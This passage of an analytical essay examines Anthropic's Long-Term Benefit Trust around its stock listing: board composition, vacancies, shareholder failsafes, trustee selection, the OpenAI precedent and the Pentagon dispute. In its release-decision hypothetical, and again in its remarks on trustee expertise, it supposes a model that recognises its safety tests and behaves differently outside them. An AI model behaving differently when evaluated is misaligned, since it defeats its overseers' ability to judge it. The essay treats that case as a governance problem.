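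The trustees have other ways to influence the company. Anthropic must tell them in advance about certain major actions. Under the charter in force before the listing, these included handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the forum user loops (2026). The trustees may also request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though Anthropic can withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' secrets.

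Anthropic consults the trust on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy before the board approves them. It also sends the trustees reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing the model. Anthropic says part of the trust's job is to advise the board and the company's leaders.

None of this lets the trustees stop a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority to manage day-to-day operations or set strategy. A Wall Street Journal article that appeared in German a few days before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), described the trust as able to block important decisions. The trustees could do so only indirectly, by persuading or replacing the directors they elected.

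On paper, OpenAI's non-profit has a power that Anthropic's trustees lack. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an agreement with California's attorney general explicitly authorizes the non-profit's safety committee to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

### A release decision, step by step

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would raise its revenue by a fifth. At its third-quarter rate of sales, delaying the release by three months would cost about $3.4 billion in revenue. The model passes its safety tests, but researchers find signs that it recognises the tests and behaves differently elsewhere. Some of them want to delay the release until they understand why.

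The executives decide first whether to launch the model. If they hold it back, the trust has nothing to do. This may well happen, since Anthropic delayed a training run in November without any public sign that its board had forced it to. The trust matters when the executives consider the evidence good enough and want to launch. By then the trustees should have the reports on the model. They can ask for more information and tell the executives and directors that they object, but they can't order a delay.

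The question might not reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on releases. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reads the filing as showing who can pause a release, and urges investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. But the board oversees the executives, so its members could raise the matter themselves. Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust, make up the board's safety and risk committee and would be well placed to do so.

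Now assume that the three directors outside the trust's control all want to release the model. The votes for holding it back come first in each count:

| | All seven seats filled | One trust seat vacant |
|---|---|---|
| Every trust-elected director votes to hold it back | 4–3: the model waits | 3–3: a tie |
| One trust-elected director votes for release | 3–4: the release goes ahead | 2–4: the release goes ahead |

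When the board is full, the trust's directors can stop the release only if all four agree. They would have to agree on how to read ambiguous evidence, with billions of dollars at stake, and outvote colleagues who know the technology better than most of them do. If one of their seats is vacant, they can only tie the vote, even if they all agree.

Before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei, having already voted for release, would then have broken the tie in its favor. It is unclear whether the new charter that came with the listing kept this rule. If it did, the trust loses its majority with a single empty seat whenever the founders' side is united.

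If the rule no longer exists, a tied motion would ordinarily fail. A tie would then block a release if executives need the board's approval to launch, but allow it if they can launch unless the board stops them. Frazier's remark suggests that the second arrangement is more likely.

The three other directors might not vote together. Amodei has also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. If he changed his mind about this model, the vacancy would hardly matter. But a safeguard that works only when the chief executive agrees adds little to his own caution.

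Anthropic's 2023 argument relied more on directors anticipating a confrontation like this than on one taking place. Directors who expect the trustees to judge them may ask harder questions months earlier, and executives who expect those questions may run better tests. The trust could do much of its good this way without a contested vote, but only if directors believe the trustees would remove someone for approving a dangerous launch.

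Removing a director is also the trust's last resort if it loses the vote. If one of its four directors sided with the executives, the trustees could replace that director and hope the new board would reverse the decision. They would first have to find a candidate, and if the seat was the designated one, they might also have to persuade the nominating committee or the employees. Meanwhile, customers would be using the model. Anthropic could still withdraw it from its own servers, but it couldn't undo an attack that somebody had already carried out with the model's help.

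The trustees can at least fill an empty seat before a crisis begins. In October, about five months after Kreps left, loops urged them to do so quickly.

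## Whether the trust is strong and independent enough for that role

Filling the empty seat would give the trust's directors a majority on the board again. But from the start, Anthropic gave shareholders a way to take away the trustees' powers, so the trustees can rely on that majority only while shareholders let them keep those powers.

### The failsafe provisions

In 2023, Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But under what it called failsafe provisions, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers even if every trustee objected. The required supermajority was to rise over time. Morley and colleagues described the provisions as a safeguard for stockholders against the trustees' actions. That purpose is reasonable, since no outsider can vote a trustee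 out and investors would otherwise have no remedy if the trustees became incompetent or began to pursue a private cause.

Anthropic did not publish the percentages, though, or the trust agreement, the contract that sets out the trustees' powers and duties. Zach Stein-Perlman criticised this secrecy in his 2024 post on AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked AI companies' safety practices. A "supermajority" might mean two thirds of the votes or nearly all of them. He thought Amazon and Google might own so much of the company that profit-minded investors could easily reach the threshold. Even without a vote, trustees may avoid provoking investors who can take away their powers.

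Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic to publish the rules for changing the trust, promise to announce any changes, and say whether the trustees had elected anyone yet. If Anthropic wouldn't publish the agreement, he thought it could at least let an auditor read it and report back. The only reason he could think of for withholding the percentages was that they would make Anthropic look bad. He didn't claim that the trust should have as much power as possible.

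### What later documents revealed

Stein-Perlman later obtained Anthropic's certificates of incorporation from the state of Delaware and shared them online (Willison, 2026). According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, there were two ways to change the trust until November 2025. One required 75% of a defined set of votes, and the other required majorities of the founders' stock and of the preferred stock, the kind that investors in private companies usually buy. If this is right, Stein-Perlman had reason to worry, because the founders and early investors together may have been able to change the trust with far less than 75% of the votes.

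The trust's position looked stronger by October 2026. loops read the latest certificate and found nothing that would let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. The trust also seemed to be a party to a private voting agreement, which might oblige it to choose directors in certain ways. On October 22, Bilanz called the trust opaque and reported that its rules were still undisclosed.

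The prospectus came four days later. Under its terms, once the founders' special share lapses, the trust keeps its role until holders of 85% of the ordinary shares vote to end it, or until the trust chooses to withdraw and the board approves, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by 凤凰网. Many small shareholders never vote, so if the threshold counts all shares instead of votes cast, ending the trust's role without its consent would be almost impossible.

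Amazon and Google are less of a threat than Stein-Perlman feared, because their Class N shares have no vote on general matters. Anthropic says these shares will generally gain a vote only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. The company has also planned for the trust losing its stock. KSL reports that if someone with no duty to the mission came to hold the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make it harder for a hostile investor to replace the whole board at once.

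Defenders of the trust are therefore right that it is harder to undo than its critics supposed, at least for outside investors.

### The seat that employees can decide

The founders are in a better position to resist the trustees. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting them overrule the trust if the employees back them. The clearest example is the designated seat, which the nominating committee can put to an employee vote. Anthropic has created Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders, which has no economic value and lets them vote only on certain limited matters.

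Anthropic's employees understand its models much better than ordinary shareholders do, and many joined because they worry about AI safety, so they might support trustees who wanted a more cautious director. But they also work for the executives, and many own shares in the company. If the trustees tried to remove a director for doing too little to slow growth, they would be asking employees to vote against their managers and possibly against their own financial interests. The trust has no majority without that seat, so its ability to protect the company from commercial pressure depends partly on employees who are under the same pressure.

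### Who chooses the trustees

Sitting trustees choose new ones "in consultation with the company", as Anthropic put it when Bernanke joined. Trustees serve one-year terms and receive pay only for their time. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

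The ban on owning shares removes an obvious conflict of interest, but only while a trustee serves. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that Cuéllar did anything improper, but he went from overseeing Anthropic's leaders to joining them, and other trustees now know they could do the same. A rule that made former trustees wait a few years before working for Anthropic would solve this.

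Trustees also have limited time and depend on Anthropic for much of what they know about the company. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Anthropic said Bernanke would also contribute to its economic research, which makes him an adviser to the people he oversees.

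Critics have proposed that the trust hire its own staff, have at least one full-time trustee, and receive reports directly from a safety researcher whom Anthropic can't dismiss. These measures would cost Anthropic very little compared with what it spends on computing, and they would probably strengthen the trust's independence more than another change to its share structure would.

### The precedent of OpenAI

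OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows that formal power over a company can have little lasting effect. On November 17 its board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman is an imperfect test of a safety mechanism, because an independent review found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, and people still dispute what happened. But it is the closest precedent for a conflict between Anthropic's trustees and its founders. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they gave way because losing the company's staff and its investors' support would have left them little to govern.

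Anthropic's structure doesn't remove that problem. Its trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei and would need the directors they elected to do it. The founders can't vote those directors out, but the seven founders have led the company since it began, and many employees joined because they trusted the founders. If those employees threatened to leave, the directors would face much the same choice as OpenAI's board. TechCrunch's report suggested that Anthropic has, in effect, written this kind of employee power into its rules by giving staff a vote on the designated seat.

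Anthropic's trustees would have a better chance if they could give specific reasons for their decision. OpenAI's board gave employees a vague reason and asked them to accept it. Hundreds of Anthropic employees signed the July letter on pacing AI development, and trustees who could point to a specific model, a failed safety test and a written warning might win over much of the workforce. Amodei could help by publicly promising in advance not to rally staff against a board that tried to remove him.

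Anthropic has sometimes sent the opposite signal. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and he returned as CEO, Anthropic's general counsel reportedly assured investors that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. That may have calmed investors, but the trust works partly by making executives expect consequences, and they have less reason to expect them from trustees who would never force a confrontation.

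OpenAI has since changed its governance. Its non-profit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for people in that position "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees don't sit on the company's board, so Anthropic's design is better in this respect.

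### From alignment research to economics and physics

Of the first five trustees, whom Anthropic named in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), only Shah remains:

| Trustee | Background | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | National security and technology policy; head of RAND | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Global health and development | From 2023; gone by July 2026 |
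| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism organisations | From 2023; gone by July 2026 |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Global health | Since 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and government | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics and central banking | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysics | Since October 2026 |

Christiano was the only trustee whose main work was making advanced AI systems safe. The trust has never replaced him with another alignment researcher, and in September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The trust has also lost a trustee from the movement in which many early concerns about AI took shape. Three of the four current trustees come from health, security and economics.

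One argument for the newer trustees is that they mainly choose directors, advise executives and judge whether the company's leaders are acting responsibly, and a person can do this well without being able to examine a model's internal workings. Bernanke, for example, studied how trouble at banks spreads to the rest of the economy, then led the US central bank through the 2008 financial crisis. He has made decisions with serious consequences on incomplete evidence, at an institution that is supposed to resist short-term pressure.

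Stubbs was on one of the teams that discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which few physicists had expected. Daniela Amodei praised him for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", according to Kahn. He also advises the US government on defence technology. Fontaine knows how governments approach security, and Cuéllar's legal background was relevant to a company that constantly negotiates with governments.

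Well-known trustees also have leverage that the trust's documents don't mention, because they can draw public attention by resigning. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, noted that critics still questioned the structure Bernanke was joining, and his reputation doesn't answer them. But if he resigned in protest, it would be front-page news and might hurt Anthropic more than a lost board vote.

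The trust's lack of an alignment researcher would matter most when the evidence is technical and ambiguous. If Anthropic's researchers disagreed about a model that seemed to recognise its safety tests, the trustees would struggle to tell a serious warning from an ordinary scientific dispute. They could ask outside experts, but only if they realised they needed to. Stubbs's scientific training will help, but filling the trust's vacant place with an alignment researcher would help more.

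### What the trust has done

The trust's public record consists mostly of board appointments, and they came slowly. The press had expected it to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent, didn't take the seat until May 2024. Reed Hastings followed in May 2025 and Chris Liddell in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement didn't say who had chosen Liddell, so loops worked it out by elimination. Popular AI recorded that the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan on April 14, 2026.

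Narasimhan's arrival gave the trust four of seven directors, its first actual majority, but Kreps's resignation in May ended it. In the three years since Anthropic announced the trust, the trust's directors had outnumbered the others for less than seven weeks.

Slow appointments don't prove neglect. The trustees had no deadline, and it can take months to find a suitable director and settle that person's conflicts of interest. They may also have had candidates ready in case of an emergency. But a body whose main power is electing directors should be able to fill a seat within a few months of a resignation, especially when that seat determines whether its appointees hold a board majority just before a stock market listing.

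The trustees' part in Anthropic's biggest decisions is harder to trace. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the trust had elected three of the company's six directors. The trustees don't appear to have said publicly whether they supported that change, the listing, or the special share that gave the founders control of the general stockholder vote.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was a clearer test of its mission against its revenue. The Next Web reported that the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A California court found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August 2026, but a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. Anthropic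 asked for a rehearing in October.

Anthropic kept to its position at real commercial risk, which counts in its favour. This is weaker evidence about the trust, because there is no public sign that the trustees influenced the decision, and the executives may have needed no encouragement. The dispute also exposed a gap in the trust's design. As *The Filing*, an essay from thesythesis.ai, argued, the trust can protect the mission from investors but offers little protection from a government. The essay goes too far in claiming that the Pentagon has "captured the mission", since Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court months later.

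The trustees occasionally comment in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress towards its mission, ends with a commentary from them. Anthropic also says the trust "has provided impartial oversight" since early in the company's history. Outsiders have no good way to check that claim, because they can't see what the trustees advised or whether anyone followed it.

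The fullest defence of the trust comes from an Anthropic employee, who argues that critics wrongly expect it to manage the company when it was designed as a backstop. Directors have so much freedom in balancing profit against the public good that it matters a great deal who appoints them. In the employee's view, today's leaders may strike that balance well without help, but the trust is meant for a time when the stakes are higher and other people are in charge. Its power to elect a majority of the board should then stop the balance from shifting towards shareholders.

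This is a strong argument for having the trust, and it explains why a healthy trust might have little to show in public. But trustees who always deferred to management would have the same public record. The standard is also modest for a company whose chief executive thinks AI might destroy humanity. Boards of ordinary companies often do little until a crisis, and if they fail, investors lose money. Anthropic's trustees may have only weeks to recognise a crisis and act, and nobody knows whether they are ready.

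More openness would help settle whether the trust is strong and independent enough. The Federal Reserve publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings three weeks after they end. Anthropic's trustees could publish similar minutes, with confidential details removed, or at least report each year whether they had objected to a major decision and what happened next.

### One company and its purpose

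None of these improvements would address the objection that Anthropic shouldn't be building frontier models at all. The trustees have no authority over OpenAI, Google or Chinese developers, so they can't slow down rivals that Anthropic's success may be speeding up.

The trustees also have to serve Anthropic's purpose. Willison found that the company's 2021 certificate committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead. Both wordings presuppose that Anthropic will develop advanced AI. A trustee could argue that acting responsibly sometimes means waiting, or even stopping for a long time, but it would be much harder to argue that the company should never have started developing advanced AI.

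The way trustees are chosen makes that argument even less likely. Sitting trustees consult Anthropic about new members, and people who reject its strategy have little reason to accept a seat. Bengio, who wants safety-minded researchers to leave frontier companies, would be an odd candidate. The trust can include people who disagree about how cautious Anthropic should be, but it will probably never include many who think the company should not exist.
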